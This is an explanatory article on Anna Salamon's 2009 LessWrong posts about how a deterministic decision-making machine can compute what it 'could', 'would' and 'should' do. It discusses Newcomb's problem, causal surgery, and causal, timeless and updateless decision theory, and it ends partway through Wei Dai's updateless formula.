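# Anna Salamon on reducing "could", "would" and "should" in decision theory

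## Background: deterministic agents and the meaning of "could"

On 2 September 2009, Anna Salamon, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, published a post on the forum LessWrong about the words "could", "would" and "should". She claimed that the designer of a decision-making machine can't take these words for granted. A deterministic machine takes only one action, so its designer has to define the other "possible" actions and how to compute their results.

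Decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, usually starts with a given list of options and a table of outcomes. Theorists then argue about the right rule for picking from the list. Salamon was asking where the list and the table come from.

A small program shows why it is hard to say what a deterministic agent "could" do. The program scores two options, giving LEFT 3 points and RIGHT 5, and returns the one with the higher score. It has no random step, so it returns RIGHT on every run, and anyone who reads the code can predict this. Yet the program also computes a score for LEFT, which is supposed to be what it would earn by returning LEFT, even though the code rules out any run that does so. A chess program does the same when it evaluates dozens of legal moves and plays one. Salamon calls a procedure that lists actions, estimates a payoff for each and takes the best a Could/Would/Should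 Algorithm, or CSA. People seem to run something similar, and if the brain is a deterministic physical system, a person choosing between tea and coffee is in the same position as the program.

### What "reduction" meant on LessWrong

Salamon wanted a reduction of "could", "would" and "should". LessWrong's readers used "reduction" in a particular sense, which they had learned from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and co-founder of the Singularity Institute. He had explained it in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, before LessWrong existed.

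Yudkowsky (2008) used the example of a Boeing 747 in *Reductionism*. Engineers model the aeroplane using airflow and lift, without quarks. In principle, a physicist could model it using only elementary particles and forces. That model would predict better, though no computer could run it, and it would contain the wings only implicitly, as something a person could work out from the particles. Yudkowsky concluded that the "levels" belong to people's models and not to the aeroplane. The wings are real, but they are not an extra ingredient in physics on top of the particles.

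"Could" is harder to reduce than a wing, because it does not obviously correspond to any arrangement of particles. Yudkowsky had described a method for such words in *Dissolving the Question*, also from March 2008. The method is to describe the mental procedure that makes people feel there is a question, in steps that are not themselves puzzling. On free will, Yudkowsky advised against arguing for either yes or no, and against stopping at a proof that the question is meaningless, since the proof would not explain why people still feel there is a question. The hypothesis that hunter-gatherers who believed in free will had more children would also fall short, even if true, because it gives a reason for the belief to exist but does not explain how a brain generates it. Yudkowsky left readers with the exercise of tracing the steps behind the free will debate, much as a programmer traces a running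 program.

Such attempts are often circular. Later in 2008, Yudkowsky complained about analyses that define the possible worlds as the "realizable" ones, a word just as mysterious as "possible".

In Salamon's engineering version of the standard, understanding a concept means knowing how to build circuits that compute it and exactly which good results an agent would miss without it. A reduction in this sense states a procedure that computes the concept and what that procedure achieves, without using the concept itself. The requirement about results goes beyond Yudkowsky's exercise, because an account might explain why people feel that they could have done otherwise without giving a designer any reason to build a machine that computes what it could do.

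### Yudkowsky's account of "could"

Yudkowsky (2008) tried the exercise on the word "could" in *Possibility and Could-ness*, published on 14 June. He expected people to object to any talk of artificial agents because a machine could not have done anything other than what it did, and so cannot make choices. He began his reply by challenging them to explain "could" without related words such as "can", "possible", "able", "choose" and "alternative". Anyone can check that there are three apples on a table. It is much less clear what state of the world makes it true that there could have been four, or how that state differs from one in which there could not have been four.

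Yudkowsky's own answer starts from some of the earliest AI programs, which were simple planners. A programmer gives the planner a starting state, a goal state and a set of actions, each of which turns one state into another. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from start to goal. One method, forward chaining, grows a collection of states outwards from the start. Whenever an action leads from a state in the collection to a new one, the program adds the new state and labels it "reachable from START". The label passes along chains of actions, just as somebody who knows how to drive from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, knows a way from San Jose to Berkeley. Once the goal has the label, the program has a plan, though it hasn't yet carried out any of the actions.

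A good planner also rules out states, sometimes many at once. Yudkowsky gives a puzzle with three boards, where the task is to cover the 24 squares of any one board with 12 dominoes. If the squares are coloured alternately, every domino covers one square of each colour, so a board with unequal numbers of the two colours can't be covered. This rules out the first two boards. A planner can also rule out states using physical law. Classical mechanics forbids perpetual motion, so an inventor can ignore every design for a car powered only by gears. The trouble about free will arises when a planner applies this rule to its own actions. If determinism makes every action except one physically impossible, the planner would have no alternatives left to search.

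In *Possibility and Could-ness*, the planner avoids this problem by labeling its own basic actions as reachable by default and deriving every other label from those. For example, a person can throw a rock, and a thrown rock breaks a window, so the person can break the window. The first "can" is assumed, not derived. Without that default, the planner would have no paths to compare.

Yudkowsky then suggests that human brains run an instinctive planner of this kind, and that its label "reachable" feels like "I can get there", as if the openness were in the world rather than in the planner. He compares this to a coin that has already landed. An observer who has not looked may give heads a probability of one half, even though the coin already shows either heads or tails. Yudkowsky calls it the Mind Projection Fallacy to treat the one half as a property of the coin, and on his account, treating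 possibility as a property of the world is the same mistake.

"I could" now has a fairly definite meaning. The speaker has found a chain of actions that would lead to the state in question if the speaker took them. Yudkowsky insists on adding "if I wanted". Suppose a man who doesn't want to die stands at the edge of a cliff. Stepping off is a basic action, so it has the label, and "I could jump off the cliff" is true from his point of view. But his brain, as a matter of physics, will consider the jump and reject it. It is therefore physically impossible that he will jump, and this is true for every observer, including him. These claims don't contradict each other, because "could" describes a step inside the decision procedure, while the impossibility concerns how the procedure ends. The impossibility can come from a complicated fact about what this particular brain will choose, without any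 barrier at the cliff's edge.

The same point holds for the procedure in general. In Yudkowsky's schematic version, the algorithm works out that output A would lead to state X and output B to state Y, finds that Y ranks higher, and returns B. One of the two suppositions is a counterfactual, a statement about what would be true if something false were true, but which one is not clear until the run is over. Yudkowsky adds that a programmer cannot save computing power by having the algorithm output the only action it can output. This is right when the programmer does not know the answer beforehand, but wrong for the LEFT and RIGHT program, which anyone could replace with a single instruction to return RIGHT. His remark therefore leaves open when the comparison is worth the computing power it uses.

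Yudkowsky also distinguishes this "could" from the one that expresses probability. "I could have a heart attack at any time" means something different from "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to". The two senses are easy to confuse because a person still weighing an action normally assigns some probability to taking it.

This account is a form of classical compatibilism, the view that people are free if they can act as they want, even if physics determined what they want. Some readers objected to it. One commenter, Hopefully Anonymous, thought deliberation might be an illusion, like that of a child who believes he is playing a video game that is on autoplay. Another answered that the child's efforts do not affect the game, whereas what a brain does causes what the body does. Yudkowsky replied that explaining deliberation does not explain it away. Both are good answers, though the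 first relies on a further counterfactual about what the body would have done if the brain had done something else.

That dependence runs through the whole account, which explains "could" in terms of which actions would lead where. The simple planner doesn't have to work out what would happen, because the programmer has supplied a table showing how each action changes each state. A driver in San Jose has a road map that serves nearly as well. An agent that has to work out the table for itself needs a rule for what to change and what to hold fixed when it supposes that it acts differently. All sensible rules give the same result in most everyday cases, but they disagree in one well-known case.

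### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it, in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). It involves a being that has often predicted people's choices correctly and has never, so far as anyone knows, got one wrong. LessWrong writers call this being Omega. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the being predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. The being makes its prediction and sets the contents of the box before the agent chooses, and the agent knows all of this.

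| | Being predicted one box | Being predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an action by how good the world is likely to be given that the agent takes it, while causal decision theory (CDT) judges an action by what it causes.

EDT recommends taking one box. Suppose the being is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make. Given that the agent takes one box, the opaque box is very probably full, so the expected winnings are 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Given that the agent takes both, the opaque box is very probably empty, so the expected winnings are 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. With these sums, EDT favours one box whenever the being's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent.

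CDT recommends taking both boxes. The choice cannot affect a past prediction, so the agent should use the same probability *p* that the opaque box is full for either action. Taking only the opaque box is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is.

Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* summarizes the original dispute. The argument for taking one box is that people who do so tend to leave rich, while people who take both tend to leave poor. The argument for taking both is that the opaque box is already full or already empty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, defenders of CDT reply to the first argument that the problem is an unusual one that rewards irrationality. Some of them grant that a rational person who expected to meet the predictor would cultivate a disposition to take one box, but maintain that the act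 itself is still irrational. This distinction is harder to accept when writing an agent's code than when judging an act, because the code determines both the disposition and the act.

A Newcomb problem can arise without a being with extraordinary powers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a worse action only has to be correlated with a good state of affairs that it does not cause. For example, two players who think alike each face a Newcomb problem in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does. One player's cooperation is good evidence that the other will cooperate, but does not cause it.

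CDT already relies on the word "would". The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who distinguished the two theories in 1978, defined CDT using the probabilities of statements such as "if I were to take one box, the being would have predicted one box". They followed a suggestion by Robert Stalnaker, who held that such a statement is true if its second half holds in the nearest world where the agent takes one box. The agent should take both boxes if the prediction stays the same in that world, and one box if the prediction changes with the choice. Salamon came to the three words through this problem, after concluding that people who disagree about it disagree about which counterfactuals to use.

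### How the posts came about

Around August 2008, Yudkowsky asked Salamon and Steve Rayhawk to try to solve Newcomb's problem together. He wanted some indication of their ability to do AI research, and the exercise would give them practice at reduction. He also wanted to know whether other people would independently arrive at his own solution, timeless decision theory (TDT), which the two had not seen. In TDT, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the abstract computation it is running. Salamon and Rayhawk, with some help from Liron Shapira, produced many notes, which then sat on their hard drives for a year.

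Salamon published an outline of a planned series on 25 August 2009, six days after Yudkowsky had posted the ingredients of TDT. According to Salamon, Yudkowsky and two regular LessWrong contributors, Vladimir Nesov and Wei Dai, had developed most of the content independently, and Salamon had learned a little of it from their recent posts. Salamon and Rayhawk had also started with what Salamon called "rather substantial clues" from Yudkowsky's public writing, and the write-up came after the theory's main ideas were public, so the project was a weak test of convergence.

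The first post after the outline, on Newcomb's problem, appeared later the same day, and the post on "could", "would" and "should" followed on 2 September. The third, Salamon's *Decision theory* (2009), came out on 6 September and uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal diagrams to compute what "would" happen. Salamon had planned more posts, but the series seems to have stopped there.

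## The argument of the post and the first objections

In the post of 2 September, Salamon asks the reader to imagine building an AI named Bob to earn as much as possible for his designer. She asks whether Bob's model of the world should contain many actions that he "could" take, each of which "would" have certain results. Rivers, thermostats and evolution all change the world without such a model. Salamon thinks we can imagine more powerful machines that also just take useful actions, so a designer who gives Bob "coulds" and "woulds" ought to know how they will help.

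### The definition of a CSA

To specify a CSA, a designer has to supply two things:

- a list of alternatives a_1, a_2, ..., a_n, which the designer simply labels as actions the machine "could" take
- for each alternative a_i, an expected payoff U(a_i), which the designer labels as what "would" happen if the machine took it

The algorithm then searches through the payoffs and triggers the action with the highest U(a_i). Nothing more is needed to define "should", since it only picks out that action. One commenter observed that finding the largest number in a list is easy, and that the hard parts are drawing up the list and computing U.

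The definition puts no condition on where the labels come from. Suppose Bob looks after a greenhouse for a day, and his designer has records of what each action earned on earlier days. Here are three ways to build him:

| Action | Average earnings on earlier days | Labels in Bob A | Labels in Bob B | Labels in Bob C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water the plants | $10 | 10 | 3 | not on the list |
| Leave them dry | $2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
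| Flood the greenhouse | −$20 | −20 | 50 | −20 |
| Bob's choice | | Water | Flood | Leave dry |

Being a CSA is neither sufficient nor necessary for success. All three Bobs are CSAs. Bob A uses the records and can expect to earn $10. Bob B uses random numbers, floods the greenhouse and loses about $20. Bob C has accurate payoffs, but his list omits the best action, so he earns about $2. A timer that opens the tap every morning would do as well as Bob A without a list or payoffs.

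### Four puzzle pieces

Salamon sets out the problem as four "puzzle pieces". The first is that CSAs are common. People, at least roughly, consider alternatives and act on the one that looks best. So do game-playing programs, scheduling software and some other animals, though far from all. This suggests the structure is useful in some way.

The second piece of Salamon's argument is that a "naïve realist" picture of choice cannot explain why CSAs are useful. In this picture, someone at a choice point has several options, all of them physically open, and careful thought lets the person get the best one. Many people think of choice this way and would find the usefulness of CSAs unsurprising. But a CSA is a deterministic machine, so "examining alternatives" and "taking an action" are both parts of a single fixed sequence of physical movements. The greenhouse timer is deterministic too, and it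 isn't clear why a machine that examines alternatives should do better than one that works in some other way.

The third piece concerns the difference between Bob A and Bob B. A chess player's "woulds" presumably have some useful property that random numbers lack. Accuracy is the obvious candidate. In the greenhouse, the designer can check the labels against earlier days when someone watered the plants or flooded the greenhouse. But Bob takes only one action on the day itself, so the other labels have no result to match. Salamon complains that it is unclear what the useful property is, or how to write an algorithm whose "woulds" have it.

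The fourth piece is that every "would" about an untaken action describes an impossible world. If Bob A's circuits guarantee that he waters the plants, then asking what would happen if he flooded the greenhouse means asking about something that can't happen. He needs a meaning for "if I flood the greenhouse" that lets him combine a model of himself flooding it with the rest of his picture of the world, without concluding that the laws of physics would have failed.

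Philosophers discuss a closely related problem. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, calls laws deterministic if two possible worlds that obey them can differ only if their initial conditions differ. Suppose that the actual laws are deterministic, that nothing ever violates them, and that a person chooses tea. A world in which the same person chooses coffee must either have started differently or contain a violation of those laws, which Gallow calls a miracle. It seems that neither the initial conditions nor whether the laws are violated should depend on a choice of drink.

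Salamon closes with three questions:

1. What are people and other common CSAs calculating when they imagine the results of actions they won't take?
2. In what sense, and in which environments, are these calculations useful? If they are not useful, how did CSAs become so common?
3. Is there more than one natural way to do the calculation, and if so, which works best?

Salamon took up the first and third questions in the next post, *Decision theory*.

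### The footnote on method

Someone who read a draft told Salamon that the question was poorly motivated. The reader asked what other kinds of agent there could be, and how modeling the world in terms of "could" and "would" could fail to be useful.

Salamon answered in a footnote with a comparison to beginning mathematics students, who expect any procedure that sounds nice to work. They add fractions by adding the numerators and the denominators, so that 1/2 + 1/3 comes to 2/5, which is less than 1/2. When a teacher objects, they demand to know why they can't, as if the teacher had to disprove the rule. They learn only with experience to treat a rule as unusable until they have a proof. Salamon wanted AI designers to be equally suspicious of concepts, and to keep analysing each one until they can build it in circuits and say how it helps the agent.

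The worry is that people's "coulds" and "woulds" may help them because of some feature of the human mind that nobody has identified. A designer who builds something similar-looking into a machine may leave that feature out and get what Salamon calls "cargo cult could/woulds". The phrase alludes to stories of Pacific islanders who built imitation runways after the Second World War in the hope that supply planes would return. Bob B is an example, because he has the list, the payoffs and the search but still floods the greenhouse.

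Silas Barta, a commenter who had raised the same criticism as the draft reader, complained that the footnote amounted to telling people they would understand one day. This is partly fair, since the comparison establishes who has the burden of proof but does not describe any other kind of agent. Another commenter described one from everyday programming. This commenter's programs divide the possible situations into cases and have a fixed action for each, and the commenter couldn't recall writing one that collected possible actions and scored them. When looking for dessert, though, the commenter would think of what was in the fridge, consider what tasted best or needed using up, and pick something. The commenter concluded that a designer can leave out the "coulds" only by working out the relevant distinctions ahead of time.

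### Impossible, or only unknown?

Several commenters denied that an agent has to think about impossible worlds. One of them, timtyler, argued that the calculation is not counterfactual from the agent's point of view, because the agent does not yet know what it will do; if it knew, it would act instead of calculating.

Yudkowsky replied that the agent must not yet know which action is best, rather than which action it will take. If an agent simply did whatever it knew it would do, somebody could tell it that it was going to shoot itself, and it would agree and do so. Another commenter explained the point using calculators. People want a calculator that gives the answer to 2 + 2, not one that gives "whatever I output for 2 + 2", since any output would satisfy the second description. Likewise, an agent that acts on its predictions about itself makes them all true, so they can't help it choose.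 timtyler denied having proposed that agents choose this way, and added that real agents need not believe what others tell them about their future actions.

The objection works for "could", because an agent that is still deliberating can treat each action as open without contradicting anything it knows. It is much weaker for "would". An agent facing Newcomb's problem doesn't know whether it will take one box or two, but this doesn't determine whether it should hold the contents of the opaque box fixed when it considers each choice. EDT and CDT both apply to this undecided agent, yet they recommend different choices. A reply in the thread pointed out that agents do manage to reason about their own undecided choices in practice, but that a formal account would need a theory of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that already follow from what one knows, such as a distant digit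 of pi. Developing such a theory was an unsolved problem.

A commenter on Salamon's *Decision theory: An outline of some upcoming posts* (2009) had argued that CSAs are puzzling because they represent situations that do not exist, whereas nobody would wonder why an artificial geologist has a concept of rock, since rocks exist. The commenter's answer was that a computer can store "Obama is president" and "McCain is president" in the same format and reason about both by the same rules. That explains how a machine can represent something unreal, but not what else it should change. For example, the stored statement "McCain is president" doesn't determine whether Joe Biden is still vice-president.

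One commenter suggested making the alternatives real. Bob could use quantum dice to give every action a tiny probability, so that each one happens in some branch of the universe, and then compute the payoff in each branch. In Newcomb's problem, however, this would lead Bob to CDT's answer without giving him a reason to prefer it. If the being can foresee Bob's deliberate choice but not the dice, the opaque box has the same contents in every branch, so taking both boxes always pays $1,000 more.

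### Planets and pebbles

Barta's main objection was that the definition of a CSA seems to cover everything. Yudkowsky had claimed that one could find the laws of physics inside a single pebble, and Barta regarded those laws as a network of counterfactuals. A planet "could" go elsewhere if other bodies had different positions and masses, and it "should" move as gravitation requires. A pebble can likewise be interpreted as an agent that assigns zero utility to everything except following the laws of physics. If everything is a CSA, a designer can't choose between building one and building something else. Vladimir Nesov had made a similar point about the outline, where Salamon contrasted CSAs with look-up tables and "non-agent-like jumbles of wires". Nesov saw an agent as one kind of jumble of wires, and as a highly compressed equivalent of a look-up table.

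One commenter replied to Barta that the "coulds" are the outputs a computation evaluates before reaching a decision, and that a planet evaluates none. Another questioned the preferences attributed to the planet. Physicists can describe an orbit as the path that minimises some quantity, but many different quantities fit the same orbit, and nothing identifies one of them as what the planet wants. Its motion doesn't even rule out that it wants to be a whale but can't become one.

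When Barta repeated the objection under the September post, a commenter proposed testing whether someone could in principle observe physical representations of the alternatives and their payoffs inside the system. A chess computer passes this test, but a pebble fails because the only representations of its alternatives are in the mind of whoever describes it. Barta accepted the test on condition that somebody specify which observations count as evidence, and said Salamon should focus on this.

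The test deals with the pebble reasonably well, and Barta's own argument that a rock is not a general-purpose computer supports it. To read an arbitrary computation into a rock's random motions, an observer needs an ever-longer interpretation, which ends up performing the computation itself. The same seems true of reading utilities into the pebble, though Barta thought being an agent in Salamon's sense required less than being a computer.

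Nesov's point is harder to dismiss. Reducing the LEFT and RIGHT program to one instruction would remove its alternatives without changing what it returns. Whether a machine is a CSA therefore depends on how it is built as well as what it does. A designer who cares only about what Bob does needs some further reason to build him as a CSA.

### Are people CSAs?

Barta also thought that Salamon was reviving a model of people as rational agents that research had long since refuted. Many human actions happen too fast for the brain to form, evaluate and compare several possible responses. Even when people believe they are weighing options, Barta argued, they usually pick one on gut instinct and adjust their conscious evaluation to favour it. In some experiments, researchers can predict the choice, and the subject then offers a plausible reason for it. Barta thought that counting the use of a heuristic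 as "evaluating alternatives" would broaden the idea of a CSA so much that it was no longer helpful.

Barta then imagined a chess program that is not a CSA. It would choose each move directly from the position, using rules such as moving a knight to a certain square whenever the bishop and pawns stand in a certain pattern. To play well, it would need very good rules, and some earlier process would have had to find them by trying things out. Perhaps evolution did this for people, whose heuristics would then be a compressed record of what had worked before.

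Other commenters doubted that CSAs were as common as Salamon had suggested. One asked whether the animals in question had all inherited the structure from a single ancestor, in which case evolution might have produced it only once. Another pointed out that people tend to invent explanations of their own reasoning, so they may have imagined that they think like CSAs and then written programs to match.

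These are good objections to the first puzzle piece. Salamon had claimed only an approximate resemblance, but the resemblance is very loose if most human action is habit and instinct. The objections don't damage the rest of the argument, and they help it in one respect. The draft reader had asked what other kinds of agent there could be. If Barta is right, people are mostly one of those other kinds, which makes it more important to know what a machine would gain from listing alternatives.

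### Chess

Chess is the easiest example of a CSA, and one commenter suspected that it had misled people about AI in general. The rules of chess define the legal moves, so the options really are there, and asking what would follow from each doesn't seem mysterious. An animal foraging in a forest might choose between lying low, shifting to smaller prey and travelling towards the sun, but something outside the CSA has to construct those options, somewhat arbitrarily, from a continuous range of possible movements.

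A reply distinguished two senses of "real" option. A physical chess program has no physically open choices, but it does have real choices in some other sense. The aim was to specify that sense and explain why thinking in those terms is useful.

Another commenter said that chess players work out what would happen after a move by applying the rules and assuming that the opponent will make the best available reply. The difficulty is finding a method that works outside chess. Deducing the logical consequences of the supposed action fails because anything follows from a contradiction.

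Suppose Bob knows that he won't flood the greenhouse. Then it is true that either he won't flood it or he will earn a million dollars, since an "or" statement needs only one true half. If he then supposes that he does flood it, the first half is false, so the second must be true, and he concludes that flooding earns him a million dollars. He could prove just as easily that flooding loses him a million dollars. A reply noted that this reasoning is valid in classical logic but not in relevance logic.

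Elsewhere in the thread, a sceptic had challenged Salamon to show even a simple agent that logically predicts broken physics and gets into trouble because of it. Later researchers described agents with a similar fault. These agents act on spurious proofs, which are valid proofs that an action leads to a bad result, but which hold only because the agent doesn't take that action.

The commenter concluded that an account of counterfactuals has to specify which other facts to change or ignore. Chess programmers get this from the rules of the game, which limit the program to facts about the board and the legal moves. Those facts don't include the program's own code, so supposing a different move contradicts none of them. Bob's designer has no existing rules of this kind and has to write them.

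## Three ways to compute "would", and why a designer would want one

### Surgery on a causal graph

In *Decision theory*, Salamon takes a set of rules for Bob's designer from Judea Pearl's work on causality. Pearl models a situation as a causal graph, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends only on the variables with arrows pointing to it. In Salamon's beach example, the season affects whether it is sunny, and the sunshine and the day of the week affect how many people come.

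Suppose somebody asks whether more people would have come last Wednesday if it had been sunny. The calculation has three steps:

1. Keep the day of the week at Wednesday.
2. Set the weather to sunny and cut the arrow that runs to it from the season.
3. Leave all the other probability distributions alone, and compute how many people come.

Salamon calls the second step surgery. It is needed because setting a variable differs from observing it. Seeing sunshine is some evidence that it is summer, but imagining switching the sun on tells you nothing about the season. Pearl writes in *Causal, Casual and Curious* that if people judged actions as though they had merely observed them, patients would avoid the doctor to make serious illness less likely, and people would tamper with barometers to prevent storms.

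Surgery also stops Bob from proving that flooding the greenhouse would earn him a million dollars. It discards whatever made him leave the greenhouse dry, so the supposed flood contradicts nothing else in the calculation. It does not specify which variables to set, and Salamon admits to skipping the translation from an English "if" into a list of variables.

One commenter objected that Pearl would call the beach calculation an intervention, not a counterfactual. "I am about to take an aspirin; will my headache go away?" is a question about an intervention. "I took an aspirin and my headache went away; would I still have it if I hadn't?" is about a counterfactual in Pearl's stricter sense, because answering it requires using what actually happened as evidence about this particular headache. Likewise, if hardly anyone came to the beach last Wednesday because the road was closed, a strict counterfactual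 would keep the road closed on the imagined sunny day, whereas Salamon's calculation ignores the actual attendance. The commenter is right about Pearl, but the objection has little effect on the decision theory. Bob compares his options before he acts, so he has no result to take into account and needs only an intervention.

### Three places to operate

The designer still has to decide which variable in the graph stands for Bob's choice. Salamon describes three kinds of CSA:

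- An **actions CSA** sets its own action.
- An **innards CSA** sets the physical circuitry between its inputs and its outputs.
- An **algorithm-output CSA** sets the output of the abstract algorithm that it is running.

In each case, the agent "could" choose any of the listed settings for that variable, and the graph after surgery gives what "would" happen. Surgery cuts the arrows into the variable, so the agent has to treat it as uncorrelated with everything except its effects.

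In Newcomb's problem, an actions CSA therefore reasons as CDT does, with a single probability *p* that the opaque box is full. An innards CSA reasons that one-boxing circuitry would have led Omega, which scanned it, to fill the box. An algorithm-output CSA reasons that Omega simulated its algorithm, so the simulation would have given the same output. If Omega never makes a mistake, the sums are as follows:

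| Kind of CSA | Payoff from one box | Payoff from both boxes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | *p* × $1,000,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | Both |
| Innards | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | One |
| Algorithm-output | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | One |

Salamon distinguishes innards from algorithm output with a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between Bob and Clippy, LessWrong's stock example of an AI that cares only about making paperclips. Suppose each gets 5 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets nothing. Clippy can't scan Bob, and Bob's circuits have no physical effect on Clippy.

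If Clippy cooperates with a fixed probability *q*, Bob expects 5*q* points from cooperating and 5*q* + 1 from defecting. An actions CSA therefore defects. An innards CSA also defects, and would cooperate only if having cooperative circuits physically caused Clippy to cooperate. An algorithm-output CSA also considers the probability *r* that Clippy's move comes from the same algorithm as its own, in which case the moves match. Cooperating therefore earns an expected 5*r* − 1 points more than defecting, so the agent cooperates if *r* is above 20 per cent.

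Choosing the variable doesn't always determine what the agent will do. A commenter imagined an Omega that looks only at the colour of a dot on each person's forehead, because everyone with a red dot has always taken one box and everyone with a blue dot has always taken both. The commenter thought every theory would tell a person with a blue dot to take both boxes. Salamon answered that an innards CSA might take one if it imagines having had different circuits since before Omega learned what the dots meant, because Omega might then have learned a different rule. An algorithm-output CSA's choice depends on how Omega arrived at its rule. The designer therefore has to specify how far back the imagined change goes and what else depends on it.

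### Timeless decision theory

Salamon equated the actions CSA with CDT, "if causal decision theory is what I think it is". The algorithm-output CSA is TDT. Yudkowsky (2009) explained in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that a TDT agent treats its choice as setting its own output and that of every copy or simulation of its computation.

Yudkowsky's argument for putting a computation in a causal graph involves two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to work out 123 × 456. Suppose an observer knows the exact physical state in which each one started. Under the usual rules for causal graphs, learning more about one calculator should not then change what the observer expects from the other. Yet an observer who sees 56,088 on the Martian display will expect the same number on Venus, before any signal could travel between them, because both displays depend on a piece of arithmetic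 the observer was uncertain about. Yudkowsky concludes that the graph needs a variable for the result of the computation, with an arrow to each calculator. TDT represents the agent's own decision as a variable of this kind and intervenes on it.

This differs from EDT, although both theories take one box. They disagree about the smoking lesion problem, which *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes while presenting a successor to TDT. In an imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding a fatal cancer is worth $1,000,000. The standard version of EDT advises against smoking, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. But the lesion doesn't compute anything about the agent's decision, so surgery on the output leaves the chance of cancer unchanged. An agent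 using this method therefore smokes and gains $1,000. Some defenders of EDT deny that it advises against smoking.

Yudkowsky said that TDT, set up correctly, solved 95 per cent of the problems of this type that he had seen in the literature. But setting it up correctly is difficult, and he conceded that he had no complete method for drawing the graph when computations depend on one another, are only loosely correlated, or reason about one another without simulating every step.

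A commenter on *Decision theory* thought "platonic computation" was starting to sound like phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed was released by burning. Another reply compared it to explaining why two plants look alike by calling both instances of a Platonic plant, instead of comparing the plants directly. These are fair warnings about metaphysics, but a direct comparison between Bob and Clippy would still need a rule for what changes in Clippy when Bob imagines deciding differently.

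### Why build a CSA at all?

Salamon ended the third post by promising to discuss when each kind of CSA is useful. That discussion never appeared, but the series outline contains a short answer.

Salamon starts with a designer who already has some way of working out what would happen. She supposes that the world responds only to what Bob does and perhaps to what he would have done given different inputs. She calls this the policy-equivalence assumption, where Bob's policy is his full rule for turning inputs into actions. If it holds, two machines with the same policy earn the same amount, even if they are wired differently.

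The designer can then put any computation inside Bob without penalty, including the one the designer would use to decide what Bob should do. Bob then computes "would" as the designer does, so when he asks what would happen if he followed a certain policy, he gets the designer's answer to what would happen if somebody built a machine with that policy. Salamon described the result as a machine that follows the policy its creator would have chosen, and identified it with UDT.

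Even a designer who believes in CDT will build a machine of this kind. If Omega is going to scan Bob after he leaves the workshop, building him to take one box causes Omega to put in the $1,000,000. The same designer would take both boxes if facing them in person. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study one way to reconcile these choices. Someone facing the boxes might suspect that they are inside the predictor's simulation, in which case taking one box would cause the predictor to fill the real box.

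So far, this shows only that the designer can build a CSA without losing anything, not that the designer gains by it. If Bob's greenhouse has 20 on-off sensors, there are 1,048,576 possible readings. A designer with unlimited computing power could work out the best action for each one and store the answers in a table. A machine that read the table would earn as much as any CSA. A designer with limited computing power does better to let Bob wait for the actual reading and work out one answer. Salamon's example is a chess machine, which has its opponent's actual move and can concentrate on that position. This is the further reason that Nesov's comparison with a look-up table seemed to require, although Salamon offered it as only part of an answer.

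The two halves of the argument don't fit together perfectly. A commenter on the outline pointed out another way the choice of algorithm affects the outcome: an agent has to decide in time to act. If Bob thinks for so long that the plants die, his wiring has affected the outcome. The designer has to assume that the table would take too much computation, but that Bob can do his share without much effect on the greenhouse.

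Salamon also discussed how heat could make the assumption fail. If Bob's processor warms the greenhouse as much as his chosen actions do, two machines with the same policy can have different results, and the best machine might not be a CSA. Salamon thought this could matter in a far future where computers run close to the physical limits of efficiency.

How an agent computes "would" can also matter because of how other agents respond to it. A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* imagined a designer entering a program against Omega's TDT programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the Clippy example. Each of Omega's programs assigns equal probability to facing a TDT program or a CDT program. Its expected score is 2.5 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. The designer therefore does better by entering a CDT program, which defects and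 earns 6, than a TDT program, which cooperates and earns 5. Yudkowsky replied that TDT was meant for cases where the other side responds only to what an agent decides, and that these opponents also respond to how it decides.

The argument relies on the designer's own "would" without explaining it. Salamon recognized a regress here, since designers with different decision theories will build different machines. She did not think it vicious, because one can study which theories lead to which machines. The outline left open how evolution, which has no "would" to pass on, produced people who are roughly CSAs.

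### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai published UDT on 13 August, 12 days before the outline. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code S and to a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and it has to choose an output string Y.

If S returns Y on input X, then every program that calls S with X receives Y. So does any program that calls a different subroutine which always gives the same outputs as S. Dai treats the physical universe as a program of this kind, with the agent as one of its subroutines. The agent may not know which program describes its universe, so it has a list of world-programs P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function U over the ways they might run. For each possible output Y, it forms a probability distribution P_Y over combinations of execution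 histories E1, E2, E3 and so on, one for each program. It then returns the Y with the highest expected utility:

Σ P_Y(E1, E2, E3, …) × U(E1, E2, E3, …)

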